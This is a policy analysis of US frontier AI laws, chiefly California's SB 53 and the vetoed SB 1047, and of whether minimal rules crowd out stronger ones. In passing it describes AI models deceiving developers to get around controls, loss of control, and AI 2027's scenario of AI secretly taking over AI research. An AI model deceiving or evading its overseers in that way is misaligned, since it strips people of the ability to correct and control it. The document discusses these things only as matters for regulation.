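# Whether agreeing on minimal AI rules blocks stronger rules for frontier AI

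## What the dispute is about

Lawmakers in the United States have been writing two kinds of rules for the companies that build the most powerful AI systems. The more modest kind requires a company to publish what it is doing about serious risks. The more demanding kind requires it to reach some level of safety or undergo outside checks. By July 2026, three states had laws of the first kind, and one of them, Illinois, had added outside checks. The dispute is over whether passing a modest law now makes a demanding one more likely later, less likely, or neither.

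Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, an essay from November 2025, was written jointly by people who expect AI to remake the world within a decade and people who expect it to spread gradually, as electricity did. Both groups wanted developers to disclose their safety measures and whistleblowers to have better protection. A policy core is a set of modest AI rules like these that people with such different expectations can all support. Part of its appeal is that they don't have to agree on a forecast first. The worry is that legislators will pass the core and stop there, leaving the most capable models without stricter rules.

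### Frontier models and two ways to regulate them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Capability is hard to measure in a statute, so California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) uses the amount of computation in training instead. The bill's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained on broad data, for a wide range of tasks, with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those in later rounds of training. Most of the bill's duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, reported that outside analysts estimated only a few models exceeded the computing threshold at the time, with more likely to do so soon.

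A disclosure rule requires a developer to tell the public or the government something, and SB 53 consists mostly of such rules. Its central requirement is that developers publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The state prescribes the topics and leaves the methods to the company. Developers must also follow their own frameworks, which goes a little beyond disclosure, but a developer that promised little could comply by doing little. The legislature more or less conceded this in the law's findings, where it wrote that collective safety would depend in part on developers "taking due care", which the law does not require.

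Stronger rules go beyond disclosure and require a level of safety or outside checking. The mildest is a third-party audit, in which an outside body checks whether a developer does what its framework or the law requires. Auditors in Illinois will compare a company's conduct with its own standards, according to *Show Your Work* (2026) from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. A federal draft of June 2026 went further and had auditors judge whether the company's measures were adequate to the risk, according to *The best AI bill yet may not get far* in the AI newsletter Transformer. The options stricter than audits are government safety standards, a duty of care (a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against harm) and a power to stop a release.

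A rule is architecture-agnostic if it applies in the same way whatever technical design an AI system has. This is separate from whether the rule is minimal, although the rules with the widest support are often both. A duty of care can be very strict without naming any technology. The developer must take precautions whether its product is a language model or something not yet invented. SB 53 requires much less, and it covers only models trained with an enormous amount of computing. If someone builds an equally dangerous system with a tenth of the computing, a general duty of care covers it and SB 53 may not.

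Singer and Phillips-Robins noted, for example, that the latest models from the Chinese company DeepSeek fell below California's threshold, although US government testers had found them far easier to hijack than comparable American models. California's legislators wrote that smaller or less advanced models might one day warrant further legislation, and they told the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year from 2027.

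The stronger California bill, SB 1047, had a similar type of threshold, and Governor Gavin Newsom gave that as a reason for vetoing it. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security". A year later he signed a weaker law that also had a computing threshold. So agreement between people with different forecasts is a reason to prefer agnostic rules, but not in itself a reason to prefer weak ones.

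### The laws so far

On 29 September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required safeguards against catastrophic harm and set up a state board to oversee frontier models. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which his office presented as a model for the nation in *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025). In December 2025, New York Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign the RAISE Act after legislators accepted a rewrite based on California's text (City & State New York, *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins*, 2025). Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with a law requiring yearly independent audits, which Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) identify in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* as the step beyond the other two states. California also enacted SB 813 in 2026,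 creating a voluntary framework for outside assessment (Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, 2026). In Congress, a June 2026 draft bill would have displaced state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Its sponsors introduced a reworked version, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). By September, Senate negotiators were discussing a draft that would create a duty of care and a power to block unsafe models, and would also override state AI laws. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relayed these terms from Reuters before any text was public.

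### What crowding out would mean

The feared effect is crowding out, in which a weak rule makes a stronger one less likely or delays it. This claim compares the actual world with one in which the weak rule never passed, and nobody can observe the second.

The timeline alone doesn't show whether weak AI laws block or encourage stronger ones, because it doesn't show what would have passed without them. California has a weak law, SB 53, and no strong one, but SB 53 can't have blocked the stronger SB 1047, which was vetoed before SB 53 existed. After the veto, the office of Senator Scott Wiener, the legislator behind both bills, complained that AI companies faced "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers". SB 53 may still have blocked whatever Wiener would have tried next. Illinois added audits to a law like California's, but this doesn't prove that weak laws lead to strong ones. Illinois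 might have passed audits anyway, or something tougher, with no Californian text to borrow.

Better evidence for crowding out would be a stronger bill that had the votes and lost them when the weak law passed, or an official who refused to support further rules on the ground that a law already existed. It could also help to compare similar states with and without a weak law, or survey respondents who have and have not heard that one exists. It would count against crowding out if stronger rules tended to come sooner where a weak law was in place, especially if they built on that law, as when auditors check the frameworks it made companies publish. It would also count against crowding out if the stronger bill could not have passed even without the weak law.

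New York comes closest to a test, but the result is unclear. The state legislature passed its stricter bill in June 2025 (Brookings, *What is California's AI safety law?*), before SB 53 became law. Hochul then proposed replacing the bill's text with California's wording. That looks like crowding out, but without SB 53 she might have vetoed the bill outright, as Newsom had done with California's earlier bill. In October 2025, Singer and Phillips-Robins thought California's law might help the New York bill's supporters argue that their state should at least match it.

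Even if crowding out is real, the weak law could still be worth passing. Suppose a strong law has a 20 per cent chance of passing if legislators hold out for it, and passing a weak law now cuts that to 10 per cent. Let *w* be the good that the weak law does and *s* the good that a strong one would do in its place. Passing the weak law is worth 0.9*w* + 0.1*s* on average, and holding out is worth 0.2*s*, so the weak law is the better choice if *w* is more than a ninth of *s*. If the strong law's chances instead start at 60 per cent and fall to 30, they are again halved, but *w* has to exceed three sevenths of *s*. The choice therefore depends heavily on how likely the strong law was to pass in the first place. The size of *w* is also unknown. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), it is too early to assess in detail how laws such as SB 53 will affect companies' risk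 management or actual harm.

### Four routes

A weak law could hold back a strong one through bargaining, public demand, copying or preemption.

The bargaining happens inside a single government, where one person or group, the pivotal actor, decides whether a bill becomes law. This is often a governor with a veto. A governor who finds a strong bill too strict may still sign it if the alternative is no law at all. Once a modest law has passed, vetoing a stronger bill leaves that law in place, so the governor gives up less by refusing.

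Minimal rules could weaken public demand for stronger ones, because voters may stop pressing for action when they hear that AI safety now has a law. Newsom's warning about a false sense of security describes this effect well, although he was criticizing the stronger bill.

Singer and Phillips-Robins observe that many states wait for another to set a precedent and then adapt its bill. A weak bill can therefore spread from one legislature to the next. Companies then have a reason to defend the common version, because any state that goes further makes the rules differ again. Tech:NYC (2025), an industry group, welcomed New York's alignment with California as a step toward "reducing patchwork policy". But Illinois did go further, so states can strengthen the text they borrow.

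Preemption occurs when a higher government's law displaces lower governments' laws on the same subject. A federal statute can set a floor, a legal minimum that other laws may exceed, or a ceiling, a maximum that they may not. One statute can do both, setting a minimum for companies and a maximum for states. Transformer pointed out that the June draft would have kept states from strengthening their frontier safety laws, so only Congress could have tightened the rules. A ceiling need not come with weak rules, as the September Senate talks showed. A ceiling can also exist without a legal limit, if governors treat California's text as the most they will sign and stricter laws are not enacted even though nothing forbids them.

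### Four positions

People in this debate fall into roughly four camps. Three want stronger rules eventually, or at least want to keep them possible, but disagree about how a weak law affects the chances of getting them. The fourth would prefer that stronger rules never pass.

Some would accept the core as a first step. The Brookings commentary describes California's approach as starting with structured transparency and using what companies disclose as evidence for later regulation. A regulator who does not know how developers test their models will struggle to write a testing standard. Transformer reported that the policy writer Anton Leicht argued for accepting the June draft, including preemption, because it would start building the federal capacity needed to govern AI, while waiting for a friendlier Congress might take too long. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode who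 worked on SB 53, gave another reason to fear delay in The New Republic's *The States Leading the Way on Regulating AI*. In his view, some companies mean to embed themselves so deeply that by the time the public demands rules, it will be too late for meaningful ones. The weakness of this position is that disclosure may yield very little. The Brookings commentary raises the question of whether the reports will become boilerplate, and even good reports do not oblige legislators to act on them.

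Others accept the minimal rules only with safeguards that keep them from blocking stronger ones. Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, opposed the June draft but endorsed the FRONTIER Act after its sponsors narrowed the preemption clause and sharpened the auditing provisions, according to a statement on Capitol Releases. An expiry date or a scheduled review can serve the same purpose. But safeguards are also open to negotiation, and a review may produce only a report. In California, for example, the Department of Technology can recommend new definitions, but they take effect only if the legislature adopts them.

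A third camp would hold out for stronger rules. Its members doubt that publishing plans does enough about catastrophic risk. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) raises the same question for policymakers and finds SB 53 "foundational but limited". They can also point to what sponsors gave up to pass a bill. San Francisco Public Press's *California’s AI safety law beats New York’s to finish line* lists liability and financial remedies among the losses. Two safety groups, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Alliance for Secure AI, opposed the June federal draft. That draft included preemption, so some of these opponents might still accept a modest law that left states free to set their own rules. Anyone who does hold out also has to reckon with what happened in 2024, when the strong bill reached the governor's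 desk and California ended up with neither version for a year.

Others welcome a low limit because they think stronger rules would do more harm than good. CalChamber, California's chamber of commerce, said efforts to promote AI safety are critical but that SB 1047 "would have stifled AI innovation". Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, whose names are also on the common-ground essay, argue in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that people can keep control of AI without drastic policy interventions. According to Transformer's summary of OpenAI's June 2026 policy blueprint, the company wants the government to be required to evaluate the most capable models but to have no power to "approve or block deployments".

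For people in this last group, crowding out would be a benefit, and the danger is that a weak measure will grow. Dean Ball, a policy writer, called President Trump's executive order of June 2026 a mistake, even though it set up only voluntary testing of frontier models, because he saw it as infrastructure for a licensing regime. Leicht supported the June draft because of a similar prediction that early institutions make later governance possible.

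## What the shared core contains and why rival camps can accept it

According to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois are built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The other candidates for a shared core are whistleblower protection, liability and independent audits.

Each of these tools has a trigger, which determines who must comply, and a duty, which is what they must do. A rule can depend on how AI is built because of its trigger, even if its duty, such as reporting a serious accident, makes sense for almost any machine. SB 53, for example, identifies the companies it covers with a definition that assumes quite a lot about the technology.

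### The tools one by one

SB 53 requires only large frontier developers, those above both the revenue and the computing thresholds, to publish a safety framework. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the developer decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, how it reviews its safeguards before releasing the model, and how it manages the risks of using the model inside the company. A developer could write about all of this for a system that worked nothing like today's language models.

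Cybersecurity is an exception. Developers must describe how they protect unreleased model weights. The statute, in AGORA's copy, defines a weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps turn inputs into outputs, which describes a neural network. If a system's abilities lay mostly in hand-written code or in a database it consulted, protecting the weights would leave much of the system open to theft.

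Incident reporting has a wider trigger, because it applies to every frontier developer whatever its revenue. It also needs an event. The statute lists four kinds:

- death or injury after someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident
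- death or injury after a developer loses control of a model
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk

Apart from the reference to weights, these describe what happened, not how the system works. A developer has 15 days to report, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. But the duty covers only frontier models, and the statute only encourages reports for smaller ones. The statute could therefore treat two identical accidents differently because of how much computing each developer had used in training, perhaps a year earlier.

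Whistleblower protection covers risks from a wider range of models. The employer must be a frontier developer, but this part of the law defines catastrophic risk in terms of foundation models, which are general-purpose models of any size. An employee of a company that has trained one enormous model can therefore report a danger from a much smaller one. But the protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. Everyone else has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The duties would suit any technology. The employer may not retaliate against these employees or use contracts to silence them, and a large developer must also give them an anonymous internal reporting channel.

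Liability depends least on design, because it usually arises from harm, and a court can ask who caused the harm without knowing how many operations went into training. SB 53 gives people injured by AI no new right to sue and does not change their existing remedies. The state Attorney General pursues the law's own penalties, which are up to $1 million per violation.

SB 53 does not require audits. A large developer must explain its approach to using outside assessors and report how far they were involved with each new frontier model, but it may report no involvement. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) recorded that an earlier version would have required independent audits from 2030.

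Whether an audit duty works the same way for every AI architecture depends on what the auditor has to judge. Checking that a company ran the tests it promised takes records and interviews, and any competent outsider could do it for any product. Judging whether a system is safe requires tests that work on that system. An auditor who relies on reading a model's written reasoning, for instance, will learn little from a model that does not write its reasoning down. So the more demanding the audit, the more often its methods will need revising as the technology changes.

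### If capable systems need less computing

If someone found a training method ten times as efficient, a system that used to take 3 × 10^26 operations to train would take 3 × 10^25. SB 53 would require nothing of a new company that built this system: no framework, no transparency report (the shorter document that accompanies each new frontier model), and no incident reports. The company's employees would not get the special whistleblower protection either.

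An established lab that has already trained a larger model would remain a frontier developer, and its safety staff would keep their protection. But the framework, transparency reports and incident reports cover only its frontier models, and the new system is not one of them. The lab could therefore release its most capable product with fewer legal duties than it had for its previous one.

The revenue test would tend to miss the same developers as the computing test. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added the revenue test in July 2025 to spare smaller startups, setting it at $100 million, and later amendments raised it to $500 million. Revenue has nothing to do with a system's design, so this half of the trigger applies to any architecture. But cheap training could let a small company reach the frontier while staying below both thresholds.

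Some of this gap is already visible. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) gives the example of a measure that early regulation relied on and that went wrong, the computing used in pre-training, which is the long first stage in which a language model learns from a mass of data. Since then, reinforcement learning, a different type of training, has become more important. So has the computing used when a finished model runs, which developers can increase to get better answers. SB 53 counts reinforcement learning toward its threshold but not the computing used to run the model.

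None of the laws that *Beyond Training* (2026) surveyed attaches a duty to the computing used to run a model. The paper cites four ways, listed by the researchers Pistillo and Villalobos, to build a frontier-level model while staying under a training threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing components of existing models, expanding a model, or using an unusually large amount of computing when the model runs. California counts fine-tuning toward its threshold, but the total may still be below 10^26 operations.

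SB 53's fixed computing threshold could miss an efficient and dangerous model, and it could also end up covering fairly ordinary ones. The computing used to train frontier systems has doubled about every six months, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). At that rate it grows tenfold in roughly 20 months. A company whose models now take 10^25 operations would cross California's threshold in under two years if it kept pace with that growth, even if its models were by then well behind the frontier.

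The case for using computing power anyway is mostly practical. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) treats it as a stand-in for capability and risk, with the advantage that the burden falls only on the handful of companies that can carry out frontier training runs, each of which does so once or twice a year. That argument assumes the threshold rises over time so that it keeps covering only a few systems, but SB 53's threshold stays fixed unless the legislature changes it.

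Earlier versions were easier to adjust. The text of SB 1047 in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* let a state agency set computing thresholds by regulation. SB 53 originally let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers it covered, but amendments replaced this power with yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology.

The statute also sets criteria for the department's definition. Developers should, if possible, be able to tell before training whether the law will apply, the test should be simple, and outsiders should be able to verify the result. These are reasonable criteria, but they favor measuring computing over capability, since nobody can test a model before it exists. Yet computing is not especially easy to verify. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that none of the regimes it examined had an independent technical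 way to confirm companies' reported training figures.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report with Scott Singer as lead writer, lists the choice of which companies to cover among the decisions California faces in implementing SB 53. On the evidence so far, that choice is the part of the law most likely to become outdated. Most of the law's duties could stay unchanged for a long time, but they are no use for systems the trigger does not cover.

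### Agreeing on a measure and leaving the reasons unsettled

People who disagree about the future of AI can support the same duties without agreeing on why those duties are right. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein called this an incompletely theorized agreement. Stix and Maas (2021) applied the idea to AI policy in *Bridging the Gap*. They thought it useful when the underlying disagreement shows no sign of ending soon and a practical problem cannot wait. One of their examples is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments adopted without sharing a theory of where rights come from.

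Stix and Maas addressed a different division from the one in this dispute. In 2021 the AI policy community seemed to them to be splitting between those working on present harms, such as biased algorithms, and those working on the dangers of much more advanced systems. They argued that policymakers would listen more readily to a united community. They contrasted a public quarrel over nanotechnology in 2003, which left the field looking hopelessly divided, with the scientists who united against anti-ballistic missile systems and helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty. These cases are suggestive but few, and the nanotechnologists might have had little influence even if they had agreed.

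They expected four benefits from such agreements in AI:

- The public would be less confused about the issues.
- Policymakers would hear integrated proposals from one expert community.
- Rules could address specific problems without assuming that AI will advance further, and without provisions that would become obsolete if it did.
- Policies would fit AI's spread across fields better, since medicine, the military and content moderation often face versions of the same problem.

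The promise of lasting rules matters most for a minimal AI law, and SB 53 only partly fulfills it. Its duty to report a loss of control will remain relevant as long as people could lose control of AI systems. But its threshold of 10^26 operations could become outdated, and Stix and Maas hoped to avoid provisions of that sort.

They also gave three warnings, one of which is that these agreements can be brittle. People who agree on a rule without debating their reasons do not know where their agreement ends, and may find out only when circumstances change. Suppose AI systems begin to do most AI research themselves. Someone who supported disclosure because they feared this may now want the power to stop a project, while someone who supported it as ordinary corporate accountability may see no need for more. The statute they both supported gives them no way to settle this disagreement.

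Stix and Maas also worried that a community that rushes to agree on policy X may cut short a conversation that would have led everyone to prefer policy Y. This resembles crowding out but happens earlier. Instead of wanting a stronger law and failing to get the votes, people who might have come to want one never do, because they stopped arguing once they had something they could all sign. This would be very hard to detect afterwards, since there would be no defeated bill.

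The remaining warning is that people may think they have agreed on a policy when they have agreed only on a vague phrase, such as "responsible AI development", that commits nobody to anything. Stix and Maas considered this the worst outcome, because the parties give up the debate about principles and get no usable policy in return. They proposed tying such agreements to concrete measures. SB 53 mostly does this by specifying documents, deadlines and fines, though it lets developers decide the substance of their frameworks.

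Stix and Maas acknowledged that their proposal assumes that AI policy is urgent and that the underlying disputes will not end soon, and that others could reject either judgment. The second is less secure for disputes over forecasts than for most philosophical disputes. Events will show whether AI transforms the world within ten years, so an agreement that avoids that question should probably be temporary.

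### What the rival forecasters signed

The joint statement that Asterisk published in November 2025 is the clearest example of such an agreement in AI, partly because the people who wrote it had so recently been arguing with each other. *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and others, depicts AI systems taking over AI research and rapidly becoming far more capable than people. Kapoor and Narayanan's Knight First Amendment Institute essay objects to treating AI as a kind of separate species. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, published by the AI Futures Project from the *AI 2027* side, rejected six of their claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can keep it safe by controlling it, without first aligning it with human values. As late as September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*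 included a section on why a "middle ground" between the two views is hard to find.

The statement came out of a workshop in July 2025, where participants spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Nicholas Carlini, an AI security researcher, brought the authors together and wrote the first draft. The authors agreed that AI is a normal technology for now, but would stop being one if "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything people can do but faster and cheaper, arrived within the next decade. The three *AI 2027* authors gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for its arrival. Kapoor and Narayanan expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years.

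None of them had to change these dates to agree on policy. Besides disclosure and whistleblower protection, they wanted developers to publish detailed reports on why they believe their systems are safe, and independent auditors to evaluate systems regularly during training and at the end. They also asked for safe harbors (legal protection for outside researchers who test AI systems in good faith) and more technical expertise in government, but their statement does not mention liability.

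The two sides' reasons remained very different. *AI 2027* warns of an intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which AI improves AI, happening in secret inside a company. Kapoor and Narayanan expect a shortage of real-world data and other bottlenecks to slow any such process. But they too would want to know early if they are wrong, and information about incidents and test results is useful even if they are right. Both sides could therefore ask for that information to reach the public quickly.

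However, the agreement depends partly on forecasts. The authors said their views of the next few years overlapped a great deal. For example, they all expected that in early 2029 AI would not be able to discover new science on its own. That forecast already looks too cautious. A year later, Ziosi described striking advances in mathematics and coding since SB 53 passed. If AI advances faster than all of them expected, their agreement will end sooner than they thought, which is the brittleness that Stix and Maas described.

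The agreement is also among six people, who represent two well-known views about the pace of AI. No legislator signed it, and no AI company signed it as a company. It shows that the dispute over forecasts need not prevent a law from passing, but other disputes still can.

### Measures that help under any forecast

The usual argument for the core is that it helps whichever forecast turns out to be right. Disclosure imposes little burden and has some value whether or not AI becomes dangerous quickly. A strict licensing scheme might save many lives if AI does become dangerous quickly and do mainly harm if it doesn't, so whether to support one depends on the forecast.

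People who disagree about how fast AI will develop can both support disclosure without agreeing that it is enough. Suppose, for illustration, that disclosure is worth 1 whether AI develops quickly or slowly, while licensing is worth 10 if development is fast and −2 if it is slow. Someone who thinks fast development has probability *p* should value licensing at 10*p* − 2(1 − *p*), or 12*p* − 2, which is more than disclosure is worth if *p* is above a quarter. A person who puts *p* at 50 per cent values licensing at 4, and a person who puts it at 5 per cent values it at −1.4. Both prefer disclosure to nothing, so both can sign a joint statement in favor of it, but the first still thinks licensing is four times as good.

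The argument is stronger if disclosure also helps people find out which forecast is right. Ziosi presents SB 53 as a response to an evidence dilemma that policymakers face, because acting early may entrench rules that don't work and waiting may leave society exposed. The law is meant to ease the dilemma by producing evidence that later rules can draw on. Ziosi traces this approach to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025).

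In the example, suppose legislators pass a disclosure law now, learn from it whether AI is developing fast, and replace it with licensing only if so. This plan is worth 10*p* + (1 − *p*), which is 5.5 to the person at 50 per cent and 1.45 to the person at 5 per cent. Both prefer it to licensing at once and to keeping disclosure permanently. But if passing the disclosure law makes licensing impossible, the plan's value falls to 1 for both. The first person then loses 4.5, ten times as much as the second, who loses 0.45. They can therefore be equally sincere in supporting the core and still disagree about how hard to fight for a clause that keeps stronger rules possible.

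This only works if the evidence arrives in time and people read it in roughly the same way. *AI 2027* expects progress to accelerate sharply once AI automates AI research, which would leave little time between a clear warning and the danger. Both sides expected AI systems to reach the top of most existing benchmarks within a few years, but they disagreed about what that would prove. Kapoor and Narayanan thought a perfect score on a test of programming tasks would not show that AI could do a software engineer's job. The other side accepted that there was a gap but thought some of these tests were quite informative about how close AI was to automating AI research. Mandatory disclosure of test results will not end this disagreement about what the tests measure, although the two sides said they were working together on better ones.

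A year after the joint statement, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, set out a position that shows how the two sides can still agree on a first step while disagreeing about the next. They sort views of AI by how seriously people take its potential to transform society and how seriously they take the obstacles to that transformation. One group thinks superintelligence will overcome the obstacles. It includes many heads of AI companies and, in the paper's account, some of the industry's harshest critics, who concentrate on slowing AI down. The opposite group treats existing institutions as fixed and wants AI to fit around them. Kapoor and colleagues want to take both the technology and the obstacles seriously, which they think too few people do.

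Much of this supports the shared core. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. They want early warnings based on evidence, and they plan to test AI on long, open-ended work, where they think it performs much worse than on tasks with easily checked answers. In a first trial, expert reviewers rejected the research papers AI agents produced.

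But the authors call resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and adapt, the most neglected defense against AI's risks. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available. If so, stricter duties for a few frontier companies would leave much of the danger unaddressed, and stronger policy might mean better cybersecurity in hospitals or faster institutional reform. *AI 2027* gives more reason to want strict rules for the companies that build strong AGI, because it treats aligning such systems as extremely important and other ways of controlling them as likely to fail. Advocates who call the core a first step may therefore disagree about what the second should be. A law that blocked tougher frontier rules would be a serious loss to some of its supporters and a minor one to others.

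### The law fell short of the agreement

SB 53 resembles the policy core but contains less than the rival forecasters agreed on. Audits are the largest omission. The joint statement calls for independent auditors to evaluate systems regularly during training, but California's law lets developers decide whether to involve outsiders at all. The law also has no safe harbor for independent researchers. The statement calls for information about safety incidents to reach the public quickly, but under SB 53 developers report incidents to a state office. Those reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the public gets a yearly summary with the names removed, starting in 2027.

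The statement appeared about two months after Newsom signed SB 53, so legislators could not have copied it, but comparing the two helps to show what limited the bill. The Assembly committee attributed the removal of audits and many other cuts to opponents' concerns. Two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed even the narrower bill, while several AI safety groups and the AI company Anthropic supported it. People with very different forecasts agreed on audits, so a dispute about how fast AI will advance does not explain why California left them out. Resistance from companies that would bear the cost, and from a governor who had already vetoed one bill, is a more likely explanation.

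SB 53 was closer to the most that could pass in Sacramento in 2025 than to the most that people with different views of AI can accept. Adding audits would not require reopening the argument about superintelligence, because both sides already support them. Illinois already has a limited version, in which auditors check a company against its own standards. The joint statement calls for auditors to evaluate the safety of the systems themselves.

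By November 2026 California was considering going further. Newsom had signed AB 1405, which creates a state registry for AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, and SB 813, which creates a voluntary assessment framework. A state report then recommended mandatory independent testing through training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The report also recommended that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies, including developers that SB 53's trigger leaves out. If the legislature adopts the testing requirement, state law will match the joint statement on audits. The report further proposes powers to shut down dangerous models in an emergency and to cap the use of AI systems that design their own successors. The joint statement doesn't cover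 either power, and the cap is much harder to support without first deciding whose forecast to believe.

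## What California gave up between SB 1047 and SB 53

SB 53 requires less than the rival forecasters agreed on. SB 1047, which Governor Newsom had vetoed a year earlier, went beyond their agreement. It would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Senator Scott Wiener wrote both bills, and the advocacy groups Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action sponsored both, so the difference between the texts is a fair measure of what they gave up to get a law.

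### The two bills side by side

SB 1047 centered on a duty of reasonable care, the ordinary standard in negligence law. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), would have required developers to take reasonable care that their models did not pose an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". That term covered mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from acts by a model that would be crimes if a person committed them.

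A court deciding whether a developer had been careful enough could have considered how good its safety protocol was, how faithfully the company had followed it, and how it compared with the protocols of companies with similarly powerful models. If the industry's practices improved, the duty of care would have become stricter without new legislation. The comparison would also have helped a careless developer if every other leading company was careless too, although the bill made none of these considerations conclusive.

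Under the ban on risky releases, each developer would have tested its own model and recorded the tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. It would not have needed a permit to release the model, but if the Attorney General thought the release was too dangerous, the state could have sued and asked a court to order the company to stop. In *SB 1047* (2024), its analysis of an earlier draft, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection stressed that this was not a licensing regime and called the requirements the "bare minimum" that Californians should expect.

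The table compares the two bills as the legislature finally passed them.

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, and some fine-tuned versions | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations; most duties apply only to developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Duty to prevent harm | Reasonable care, and no release if the risk is unreasonable | None, apart from following the developer's own framework |
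| Shutdown | Developers must be able to shut down training and every copy they control | No requirement |
| Audits | Yearly from 2026, checking compliance with the statute | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, including events that only raise the risk of harm | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger; mostly for events that cause harm |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, including contractors and unpaid advisers who work on risk | Employees whose job concerns critical safety incidents |
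| Penalties | Up to 10 per cent of the model's computing cost, then up to 30 per cent, if a violation causes harm or an imminent threat | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Liability | The Attorney General can seek damages, including punitive damages | No new claim for damages from harm caused by AI |
| Regulator | A nine-member Board of Frontier Models | No new body |
| Cloud companies | Must identify customers who buy enough computing to train a covered model | No requirement |

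The bills' incident reporting rules differ in more than their deadlines. Suppose a thief copies the weights of a frontier model but nobody is harmed yet. If the theft made a catastrophe more likely, SB 1047 would have required the developer to tell the Attorney General within 72 hours. Under SB 53, the developer does not have to report the theft unless it leads to death or injury, and by then it is too late for the state to do anything about the stolen copy.

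The two bills' penalties differ most for the most expensive models. For a model that took $100 million of computation to train, SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. For a $1 billion model, the limits would have been $100 million and $300 million. SB 53 limits the penalty to $1 million in all of these cases. A company with over $500 million in revenue could treat that as a cost of doing business.

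SB 53 is stricter in a few places, though. SB 1047's percentage penalties would have applied only when a violation killed or hurt someone, damaged or misappropriated property, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. If a developer failed to publish its protocol, the Attorney General could have asked for a court order but not these penalties. SB 53 allows a fine for failing to publish a required document, even if no harm follows.

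SB 53 also drops SB 1047's requirement that a model cost more than $100 million to train. As computing gets cheaper, a training run of 10^26 operations will eventually cost less than that, and SB 1047 would then have stopped covering such models. The state could have changed the bill's computing threshold by regulation, but only the legislature could have changed the cost threshold. Under SB 53, the developer of such a model still has to report incidents, though a company with little revenue does not have to publish a framework.

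The missing regulator matters mainly for keeping the rules up to date. SB 1047 would have required California's Government Operations Agency to revise the computing thresholds every year and write rules for auditors. The board, which would have included experts in AI safety, weapons and cybersecurity, would have had to approve changes to the thresholds. SB 53 divides the work among existing offices, with incident reports going to the Office of Emergency Services. The state's Department of Justice expected to need eight staff and about $2 million a year, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), although that estimate assumed the department would also review the incident reports.

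### Earlier concessions and the votes

Wiener softened SB 1047 before it reached the governor. The June 2024 draft would have created a Frontier Model Division, a state office to accredit auditors, review developers' yearly certificates and charge fees. The versions collected in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) show that later amendments removed this office and the requirement that developers certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. One supporter told CalMatters (2024) that losing the division weakened the bill, but he still wanted it to pass. The June draft also required protocols that gave "reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk, while the final text required only reasonable care. The amendments made the audit requirement stricter, however, by moving its start date from 2028 to 2026.

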